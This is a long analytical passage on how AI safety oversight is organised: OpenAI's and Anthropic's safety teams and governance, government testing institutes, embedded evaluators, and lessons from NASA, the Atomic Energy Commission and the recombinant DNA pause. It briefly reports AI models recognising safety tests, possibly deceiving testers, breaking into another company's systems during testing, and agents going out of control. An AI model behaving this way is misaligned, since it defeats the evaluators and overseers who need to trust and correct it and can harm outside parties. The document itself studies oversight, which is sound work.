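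Engineers listen early to a safety chief who can block a release, because they don't want to learn of her objections in the last week before launch. But she will also get the blame for every delay and little credit for the disasters she prevents, so she may block too much or, if she fears for her job, almost nothing. If she can only advise, one executive is clearly responsible for the decision, but he can ignore her without consequence. A company could require him to put any decision to overrule her in writing and send a copy to the board.

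A safety chief who reports to the head of product works with the person who can fix a fault fastest, but who also loses most from a delay. If she reports to the board instead, the directors have less at stake in any one launch, but they meet only a few times a year and know mostly what managers tell them. Her independence probably depends more on who can dismiss her or cut her budget than on whom she formally reports to.

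### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI tried a separate team with a guaranteed budget, which it announced in *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023. The team was meant to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who already ran alignment research. Most of Leike's existing team joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

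OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. This was probably much less than a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would use in that time, although some readers took it to mean a fifth. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, to use evenly over four years. The pledge would give safety 5 of the 25 units available each year. If OpenAI bought enough additional compute to double its total every year, those 5 units would fall from 20 percent of its compute in the first year to 2.5 percent in the fourth. OpenAI also dedicated the compute to the problem of alignment and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other teams' work toward the pledge.

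Even on the narrow reading, OpenAI seems to have broken its promise. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised compute. It got far less, through an ordinary budget that managers reviewed every quarter, and its requests for more chips were repeatedly turned down. Nobody had settled how to calculate the 20 percent. These sources were anonymous and mostly sympathetic to the team, but OpenAI has not published figures that contradict them.

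Sutskever and Leike resigned within hours of each other on 14 May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that week and told reporters it was spreading the researchers across the company to help meet its safety goals. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that there was a lot more to do. He and Greg Brockman, the company's president, also defended OpenAI's record on testing models before release.

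Sutskever's departure is weaker evidence about compute than Leike's because Sutskever had another reason to leave. As a director, he had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and Altman returned four days later. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety.

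OpenAI had a reasonable case for spreading the researchers across the company, since people who work beside the engineers can influence a model while it is being built. But the Superalignment team had already shown that a separate team could produce useful research. Five months after it started, it published a paper on having a weak model supervise a stronger one, a problem Anthropic later gave its AI agents. Closing the team also removed the only safety budget at OpenAI that outsiders could check against a public promise.

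OpenAI continued reorganising in September 2024, when it created a Mission Alignment team of six or seven people under Joshua Achiam to explain the company's mission to staff and the public. A month later it closed a small group that advised on readiness for very powerful AI. In February 2026 it ended the Mission Alignment team, moved most of its members to other groups and made Achiam "chief futurist". OpenAI described the change as routine, and very little technical research can have depended on the team. Still, the company had closed three groups with a safety or mission role in 21 months, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the work continued.

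OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release it. Stokel-Walker explains that a Safety and Security Committee can overrule them. The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

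That is more power than the Superalignment team had. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and may be influenced by its profits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. It isn't publicly known whether the committee has ever stopped a release. It could have stopped Astra, which OpenAI released even though its testers reportedly couldn't tell whether it was safe. The committee may have had good reasons for allowing the release, but they aren't public.

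### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, the company would stop training stronger ones until the safeguards caught up. Under the policy, a safety team only had to show that a model's dangers exceeded its safeguards, without having to win an argument about revenue.

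Anthropic dropped that promise in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. It now publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", which sets goals for its safety work, and regular "Risk Reports" on the dangers of its models. Outsiders review some of these reports. The company would still delay development if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was serious, but it does not promise to wait if a rival is close behind. It separately lists the precautions it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

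Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The most careful developers would fall behind, leaving the least careful to set the pace. Anthropic added that its thresholds were harder to apply than it had hoped, because it often could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed one. It also thought no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as security against a determined government.

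Critics answered that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and that Anthropic had abandoned its promise as that moment approached. The company also decides for itself whether it is in the lead. Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft, welcomed the plan for more open reporting. But he took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could rise gradually without ever causing alarm.

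Kaplan's argument is sound but incomplete, and the race model described earlier supports it. It explains why a company might be tempted to break its promise, but that temptation is also why outsiders wanted a promise. Like OpenAI's safety staff, Anthropic's must now persuade their leaders in each case.

Anthropic's behaviour since then fits the new policy. In April 2026 it restricted access to Claude Mythos because of the model's hacking skills, and in June it released a version with more safeguards to the public. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that Anthropic had waited when it felt it was ahead (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026).

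When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Dario Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He made no exception for cases where a rival was close. On thezvi's reading, this promise goes further than the February policy and what Anthropic told investors. If he meant it as a commitment, Anthropic could write it into the policy, so that staff could cite it if he broke it.

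### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's board has seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees who own no shares in the company, can elect most of them. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, October 2026) explains that before the listing, the trust chose four directors, ordinary shareholders two and holders of preferred shares one. One of the trust's four seats was vacant.

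For the listing, Anthropic created a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters and gave it to a company owned by its seven co-founders. A majority of the seven decides how to vote that share, so any four can outvote everyone who bought shares on the stock exchange, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The listing also changed the trust's position.

| | Before the listing | After the listing |
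|---|---|---|
| Trust's seats | Trust fills all four | Trust fills three; the fourth also needs a board committee's consent |
| Other three seats | Shareholders fill them by class | Founders can decide the vote |
| Who can end the trust | A large majority of shareholders | All seven founders, plus a majority of voting shareholders |

The committee's consent matters because the fourth seat can break a tie between the trust's other directors and the founders' three directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the founders are likely to control the committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on it, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

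The rules for ending the trust have moved in the other direction. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Fortune (2026) reported in June that investors could still terminate it. Now any founder can veto ending the trust, so investors can't end it by themselves.

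Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told DT Next's *Corporate experiment* that the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed. On balance, power moved from investors to founders. This shift protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster growth, but gives little protection if the founders want to release a model too soon.

Suppose the safety staff want three more months to test a model and the chief executive refuses. The trustees can't order a delay, and they can't dismiss him directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They can replace three directors and ask the committee to accept a fourth. If it refuses, the three new directors will need the vote of the director already in that seat. If the trustees win, the founders can try to dissolve the trust, but all seven would have to agree and get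 other shareholders' support. Roberto Tallarita, also at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees might act together to do this in such a dispute.

All this could take longer than the delay the safety staff asked for. It also depends on the trustees hearing about the dispute in time and understanding it. The trustees include a former chairman of the US central bank and a leader in global health. thezvi considers the trust a good governance body but not a safety body. The board also has a safety and risk committee with two members, one who runs a drug company and one who used to work in the White House. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say on a release.

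The listing also gave more people a reason to care about the share price. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, and employees hold an estimated $232 billion in total. If a delay lowered the share price by 10 percent, each founder would lose more than $2 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, so most of that loss would fall on charities, but the employees who would have to support a delay haven't all made the same pledge.

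### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers leave more of this power with one or two people. Google DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind's internal councils review safety, but they work within Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose two founders hold a majority of the votes. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public weeks before it published a safety report, and defended the delay by calling the model experimental. It did better with Gemini 3 Pro that November, when it published a separate report on the model's most dangerous capabilities.

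Meta moved towards having safety staff in every team. In 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI group and sent most of the members to teams building generative AI. Documents leaked in 2025 showed that it planned to have AI carry out up to 90 percent of the risk reviews for changes to its apps. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so other shareholders can object but can't make him act. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after resisting shareholders' proposals on the subject for years. Zuckerberg would also make the final decision on how Meta handles the risk of a model escaping control, though that is a different problem from harm to children on social media.

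xAI, now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, has no prominent safety department. Musk defended this in February 2026, arguing that safety is everyone's job there and that a department without power only reassures outsiders. He has a point about departments without power, but former employees told The Verge that month that little safety work was left at xAI, and a few weeks earlier its chatbot had been producing sexualised pictures of real people at users' request. Even if safety is everyone's job, somebody has to be able to say no, and SpaceX's stock market listing in June concentrated power in Musk.

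### NASA's two lost shuttles

NASA lost two space shuttles with 14 people aboard, despite having safety offices, written rules and thousands of able engineers. *Challenger* broke up just after launch on 28 January 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed to hold back hot gas in one of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. The forecast was far colder. NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers talked it over among themselves, and the company withdrew its objection.

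The engineers' data looked weak partly because the group concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and those had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, looked at all the flights and found that seals had been damaged on all four with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. It also found that nobody had invited the safety staff to the discussion. At the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, the head of safety and quality reported to the man in charge of developing the hardware. The officials who gave the final approval never heard about the objection.

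The sociologist Diane Vaughan looked further back in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The original design allowed no damage to the seals. When engineers found some on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they studied it, calculated that the seal could survive worse and continued the flights. The next damage they found seemed normal, and later so did somewhat greater damage. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She argued that most of the people involved were conscientiously following NASA's procedures, so stricter obedience to the rules would not have saved the crew.

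NASA lost a second space shuttle on 1 February 2003, when *Columbia* broke up on its way home because insulating foam had punctured its wing during launch. Foam was never supposed to hit the shuttle, but it had come loose on at least 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for satellite images of the wing, and managers turned them down. NASA was trying to meet a space station deadline in February 2004, and headquarters had handed out a screensaver that counted down to it.

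The *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that safety staff had attended the key meetings and said very little. The shuttle programme paid for much of their work. Its managers, who were responsible for cost and schedule, could waive technical requirements that a flight didn't meet. The board thought that anyone in that position would end up trading safety margins for time. It recommended a separate technical authority, funded by headquarters, that would control the technical requirements, decide on every waiver and have no responsibility for schedule or budget.

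NASA adopted a weaker version. Before a launch in July 2006, its chief engineer and its safety chief both recorded their opposition to flying until engineers had fixed another foam hazard. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and publicly explained why he accepted the risk. That crew and every later shuttle crew came home safely. This doesn't prove Griffin was right, but everyone could see that he had made the decision and who had objected to it.

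AI developers can also get used to known faults, as NASA did with the shuttle. If one model recognises safety tests and no serious harm follows its release, the same fault in the next model looks less alarming, even if that model could do far more damage. A developer could copy NASA's remedy by giving one officer sole power to waive its safety requirements and funding that officer's team from a budget that no product manager controls. This would be harder for an AI developer than it was for NASA, because AI researchers often can't tell whether a fault is getting worse, whereas NASA's engineers could inspect the shuttle's seals after each flight. NASA also grounded the shuttle for more than two years after each accident, and an AI company would find it very hard to pause for that long while its competitors kept going.

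### What an outsider can see

Reorganisations are the most noticeable sign that a company may be cutting its safety research, but they are also the easiest to misread. When a company closes a safety team, a journalist or funder can look up where the team's members work a year later. If most have left or moved to product work, the company has probably cut its safety research, however it described the change.

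A compute pledge means little if nobody has settled how to calculate it, as happened at OpenAI. A company also invites suspicion if it publishes a safety report weeks after the model, or loosens a safety rule shortly before a new model would have broken it. Officials can compare a company's successive reports for the drift Vaughan described, in which the company calls a fault a serious concern in one report and "similar to previous models" in the next.

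Contracts can also discourage former staff from speaking openly. Soon after Leike resigned, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI released former employees from the promise, but their silence until then was not evidence that they were satisfied.

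A regulator or large investor could ask each developer how often its safety staff objected to a release or training run in the past year, and what happened each time. A company that reports no objections either has very safe models or staff who have stopped objecting. If it reports several objections and overruled them all, its safety team is only advisory in practice, even if the team formally has a veto.

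## Government bodies and independent researchers

Government testers and independent researchers can publish results that a company's own safety staff might lose their jobs for publishing. But most depend on the company they study. They need access to its models, enough compute to run them, staff who understand them, protection from lawsuits and freedom to publish.

A researcher with an ordinary paid account can question a model and record its answers, but she needs its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, to examine its internal activity. If the model has learned to deceive people, she may also need earlier versions and the training data to find out why. Downloadable models come with their weights, but they are months behind the best closed models and may not have the fault she wants to study. Terms of use also commonly forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards, which testers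 have to attempt. A researcher who does this without the company's permission could lose her account or be sued.

A company can influence what the public learns by blocking unfavourable reports, without asking for changes to any of them. Suppose testers find serious faults in three of ten models, and the developers have to approve each report. If the developers approve all seven favourable reports and one of the three unfavourable ones, every published report could be accurate, but readers would see a serious fault in only one model out of eight.

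METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models, has worked under milder limits. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read unpublished evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR says that it wrote each company a private report and that the company could then approve which unpublished evidence METR used. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's own report relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR tries to mark each conclusion that rests on such evidence, so that readers can see which ones they can't check for themselves.

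### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote nuclear technology and police its safety. Its best-known dispute was about what happens when a pipe breaks in a reactor and the cooling water escapes. The core stays hot even after the nuclear reaction stops, so an emergency system has to flood it within about a minute or it may melt.

In late 1970, engineers in Idaho tested a small model of a nuclear reactor's emergency cooling system. Steam escaping through a break in the model swept the emergency water out with it. The model was too crude to prove that a real system would fail, but the computer programs used to design real systems had predicted a different result. By then, electricity companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on reactors.

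In June 1971 the AEC adopted interim safety rules that every reactor in operation or awaiting a licence could meet. The rules assumed that the core would keep its shape during an accident. Researchers at Oak Ridge, another AEC laboratory, had found that fuel rods swelled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the maximum the rules allowed. The AEC cancelled funding for those experiments the same month it adopted the rules. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, the source of this account, is a chapter written soon after the dispute. It sides with the AEC's critics, though much of it is based on sworn testimony and the AEC's own documents.

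One official, Milton Shaw, ran both reactor development and reactor safety research. A reporter for *Science* found that $12 million, or 8.5 percent of what Congress had provided for safety research from 1965 to 1968, was spent on other things or not spent at all. That loss was fairly small, and Shaw's power to decide which experiments continued and what researchers could write about them probably did more damage.

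Public hearings on the rules opened in January 1972. Environmental groups relied on the Union of Concerned Scientists, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and especially on Henry Kendall, a physicist, and Dan Ford, a young economist. Neither was a reactor expert. They made progress because the AEC's own scientists talked to them and the threat of a lawsuit made the AEC release most of its internal memos on the subject.

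Two senior AEC reviewers, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned in one memo that nobody could predict the cooling system's performance well enough to license reactors. The Oak Ridge scientist whose fuel-rod experiments the AEC had cancelled read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his doubts. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho, testified that his laboratory had been forced to remove almost all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. Shaw accepted the word "censoring" but argued that reports should contain facts, not speculation. Haire thought Shaw's office mainly wanted to avoid questions from the public.

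Rosen was moved to an advisory post as the hearings began, and Haire lost his job some time after he testified. Officials denied punishing Haire. *No Undue Risk*, a history by the NRC, which took over the AEC's regulatory work, leaves open whether the AEC meddled with research. But it confirms that safety research had to compete for money with more popular development programmes, and that the AEC's staff struggled to write well-supported rules because they lacked important research.

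In autumn 1972, halfway through the hearings, the AEC told its local licensing boards to ignore the cooling question and go ahead with 17 new plants. It issued its final rules in December 1973. Kendall had dismissed the staff proposal behind them as largely "cosmetic", but the NRC history describes rules so strict that some designers changed their fuel and one company closed an old plant. Both views may be partly right, since the rules changed some equipment but couldn't supply the missing experiments.

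### What the split changed

Safety research began to improve before Congress broke up the AEC. In May 1973 its new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took research on the safety of conventional reactors away from Shaw, who resigned within weeks. The AEC also greatly increased its spending on emergency cooling research after the hearings.

In October 1974, President Ford signed the law dividing the AEC. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) gives January 1975 as the start of both successors, the NRC and an agency for energy research and development. The law also set up a research office inside the NRC, so a chairman who disliked the office's findings couldn't simply abolish it. In the late 1970s and 1980s, when dozens of plants were already running, researchers in Idaho finally tested emergency cooling on a much larger scale.

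The money didn't last. The table uses budget figures published by the NRC, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Year | Research funding ($ million, 1975 prices) | Share of the NRC's budget | Research staff (FTE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 61.2 | 41% | 94 |
| 1981 | 129.5 | 44% | 155 |
| 1983 | 110.0 | 40% | 140 |
| 1991 | 36.1 | 17% | 120 |

Between 1981 and 1991 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's total budget fell by 26 percent, while its research funding fell by 72 percent. Some of the research cut was reasonable, since the largest experiments had ended and companies had stopped ordering reactors. But a National Academies committee found a "continuing erosion of research competence", with fewer and fewer senior research staff who had done research themselves. Putting safety research in a separate agency can protect it from a rival programme in the same organisation, but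 still leaves it vulnerable to the agency's budget cuts.

The NRC also inherited some of the AEC's habits. The Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident, found in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the regulator. In 1980 the GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in its own report, *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, that the NRC relied too heavily on the AEC's policies and procedures.

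Some of the reasons had little to do with who employed the regulators. The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* describes an inspector who finished checking the plant shortly before the accident. He had read the company's records and interviewed its staff, but hadn't examined any equipment. Another inspector spent about five months trying to interest his superiors in an incident at a different plant, where operators had wrongly shut off emergency cooling water. He reached two of the NRC's commissioners a week before the operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake.

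The NRC also did its full safety review only after a company had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars. The inquiry thought this could make officials reluctant to order major changes. A reviewer who first sees an AI model a few days before its release is in much the same position.

Separation was still worthwhile. It gave safety researchers an employer that wasn't trying to build reactors. Their funding also doubled in the first six years, though the accident may have contributed to that. People who want to copy it for AI would also need to secure funding, give researchers first-hand access and require someone to respond to their warnings.

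### Government institutes today

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded government body that tests frontier models. A column in Mint's *AI oversight* puts its budget at about £66 million a year and its American equivalent's at $10 million, roughly a ninth as much. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If spread over three years, that would raise AISI's budget to about £106 million a year.

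AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, a large team for a government body of this kind. But it has depended on developers' cooperation and has no power of its own to stop a release. The government also wants a bigger British AI industry, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented safety spending alongside support for British AI firms. This is a weaker form of the AEC's conflict, because AISI doesn't itself have to build up the industry. Security also got most of the package, more than £415 million out of over £700 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026).

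The government is also setting up a £40 million unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit could produce useful research that AISI's pre-release tests can't, because real incidents leave records of what a model did in situations nobody designed as tests. It will need access to the developer's records to do this.

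Another part of the package, a new biosecurity initiative, depends directly on AI companies. It will get £165 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their list price, but researchers may come to rely on them. The government could protect the researchers by getting the companies to guarantee the credits for several years, whatever the research finds.

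The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American business. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the government renamed it and added the task of protecting American companies from burdensome foreign rules. It is therefore closer to having a dual mandate than the UK's AISI is. It has tested models under voluntary agreements, so developers can decline to answer its questions. On $10 million a year, it would also struggle to compete for staff. Some companies pay researchers $500,000, and twenty salaries of that size would use up the whole budget.

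The European Union's AI Office has much stronger legal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI through the office. It can demand documents, require access to a model for testing and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its latest quarterly level for a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them do work other than testing models, such as promoting European AI. It gets technical help from outsiders, including METR.

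### Days to test a model

In July 2026, several outside testers said they were falling behind. Some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Many also had to share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached the usage limit. These complaints come from people who want more access, and nobody has published average testing times. But a test of a few days can't find faults that appear only in longer tasks, however good the testers are.

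Good tests are also getting more expensive. Frontier models do so well on routine hacking tests that the scores no longer distinguish between them. The testing company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder version of one test, requiring models to find and exploit serious software flaws that were not publicly known. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a test with 30 flaws would cost $1.5 million to $3 million, or up to 30 percent of CAISI's annual budget. One frontier developer told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would save money but expose other people's computers to the danger the test is meant to measure.

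Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, thinks most of these problems arise because developers give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". A tester who demands another two weeks, or publishes an embarrassing result, may not be invited back. Chan didn't claim that anyone had changed a finding for this reason, but a tester could be influenced without noticing.

Giving outside testers more time just before release wouldn't prevent harm that happens earlier. OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should start work much earlier because a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests. They would need to work inside the company to do that.

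### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers now have several reasons to give outside evaluators access. Illinois law requires audits whether or not developers want them. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to using independent external auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised that month to host "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would work inside the company with access like an employee's.

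Requiring developers to hire auditors creates demand for audits but doesn't make the auditors independent. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has an obvious reason to prefer a lenient one. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly and with which it already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, saying that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

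Nonprofits that use their own money avoid that conflict, but there are few of them, and their donors may have interests of their own. A government could also charge every developer a fee and assign the evaluators itself. Evaluators would then have no reason to please the company, but they would depend on officials, which caused problems for the AEC's scientists.

Anthropic has since given METR much better terms. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks, company computers and access to internal systems similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Days before Anthropic announced this arrangement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outsiders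 could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell well short of what Sam Altman had promised. The table compares some of the arrangements.

| Evaluator and host | What the evaluator can study | What it can publish |
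|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, through six staff | Its findings on risks, incidents and company practices; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, through six staff for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
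| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR will also look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, though it had proposed a much broader survey. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, which Zvi thinks looks more like contract work than an independent check. None of the four will examine whether OpenAI keeps its safety promises.

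Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. The rule keeps unverified claims out of Apollo's reports, and Apollo can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But under such a rule, a scientist like the one from Oak Ridge, who told the AEC hearings how many of his colleagues had doubts, would find it much harder to get that information into a report.

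Staff may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, apparently over how they shared information with outsiders. All three criticised the new agreements, though people who have just been dismissed may judge their former employer harshly. It isn't publicly known whether the dismissals were justified, but either way they will probably make other employees more reluctant to volunteer information.

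These projects are too new to judge by their results. A funder or official can check whether each report lists what the evaluators asked for and didn't get, and whether the developer renews the agreement after a critical report. It would be a bad sign if the reports described tests in detail but never explained what the results meant for the next release. Shaw's office left the reports from Idaho in roughly that state.

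### Computing for universities

Universities once built many of the leading AI models. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* that industry's share of the largest models had risen from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. According to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which uses a broader list of notable models, industry produced nearly 90 percent of those released in 2024. The two lists aren't comparable, but academics account for a small share of both.

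Academics can look for faults in small or downloadable models, and many do. But they can rarely find out how a safety method behaves when a company trains a frontier model with it, because they can't afford the training and the company doesn't have to share its results.

Nvidia has pledged $250 million of computing for British researchers, which should help with the cost. Its cloud partners in Britain will provide the machines, and Nvidia says most of the computing will go to the wider AI safety and security research community. The pledge works out to $50 million a year, which is a lot for academics but only about 27 hours of OpenAI's reported cloud spending in 2025.

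Some of the computing may also go to work that makes AI more capable. One of the three named recipients, led by the University of Oxford, studies how AI systems can keep learning and adapting alongside people. Another, led by University College London, explores new open-source designs for AI. Both projects could make AI more capable as well as safer, so the full $250 million shouldn't count as safety research until Nvidia or the universities publish a list of projects.

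Nvidia earns most of its money by selling chips for AI, so it has an interest in how people see the technology's risks. But it has less reason than a frontier developer to worry about a bad result for one particular model, and researchers who use its machines don't need that developer's approval to publish. The chips don't come with access to closed models, though, so a British team that wants to know whether the latest one would deceive its testers will still have to ask the developer for it.

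## Slowing capability work so that safety research can catch up

Money, staff, compute and access can all speed up safety research. Companies and governments can also give it more time to catch up by pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability work without necessarily stopping it. The extra time helps only if people use it to learn something they need to know. Advocates of pacing often cite the biologists who stopped some of their own experiments in 1974 until they had agreed how to do them safely.

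### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in laboratory animals, and Berg postponed the experiment after a colleague asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people.

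In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The letter also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to study the dangers and draw up rules.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to lift the moratorium for most experiments, keep a few off limits, and contain each permitted experiment according to how dangerous it might be. A low-risk experiment needed little more than good laboratory practice, while a high-risk one needed sealed equipment and a bacterium too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the NIH issued rules along these lines, and scientists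 who ignored them could lose their grants.

Nobody at the Asilomar meeting had a suitably weak bacterium. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, and his colleagues built one, χ1776, though it took longer than people at the meeting had hoped. It needed a nutrient that the human gut doesn't supply, and bile killed it. Curtiss also learned from the work that even the ordinary laboratory strain survived poorly in people. He had been one of the more worried scientists, but in 1977 he told the NIH that he no longer considered experiments with the ordinary strain dangerous.

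The NIH tested one of the original fears. A team led by Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe put DNA from polyoma, a virus that can cause tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The new rules required the most secure type of laboratory even for this safety experiment, and a local resident sued unsuccessfully to stop it. In the results, which the team published in 1979, mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. Some other arrangements of the viral DNA did infect mice by injection, though far less readily than the virus itself. Two critics argued in *Nature* that the results were less reassuring than the NIH claimed.

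The NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978 and went further in 1980. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

The moratorium lasted seven months and produced an agreement about how to proceed. Most of the evidence came over the next four years, while research continued under restrictions. The case is therefore better support for slowing research than for stopping it completely.

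### What made the pause productive

Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and the scientists who ran them mostly knew one another. The NIH paid for much of the American work, so it could enforce its rules by threatening to withhold funding. Laboratories could also answer the main safety questions by experiment. For example, a microbiologist could feed bacteria to an animal and count how many of the bacteria survived.

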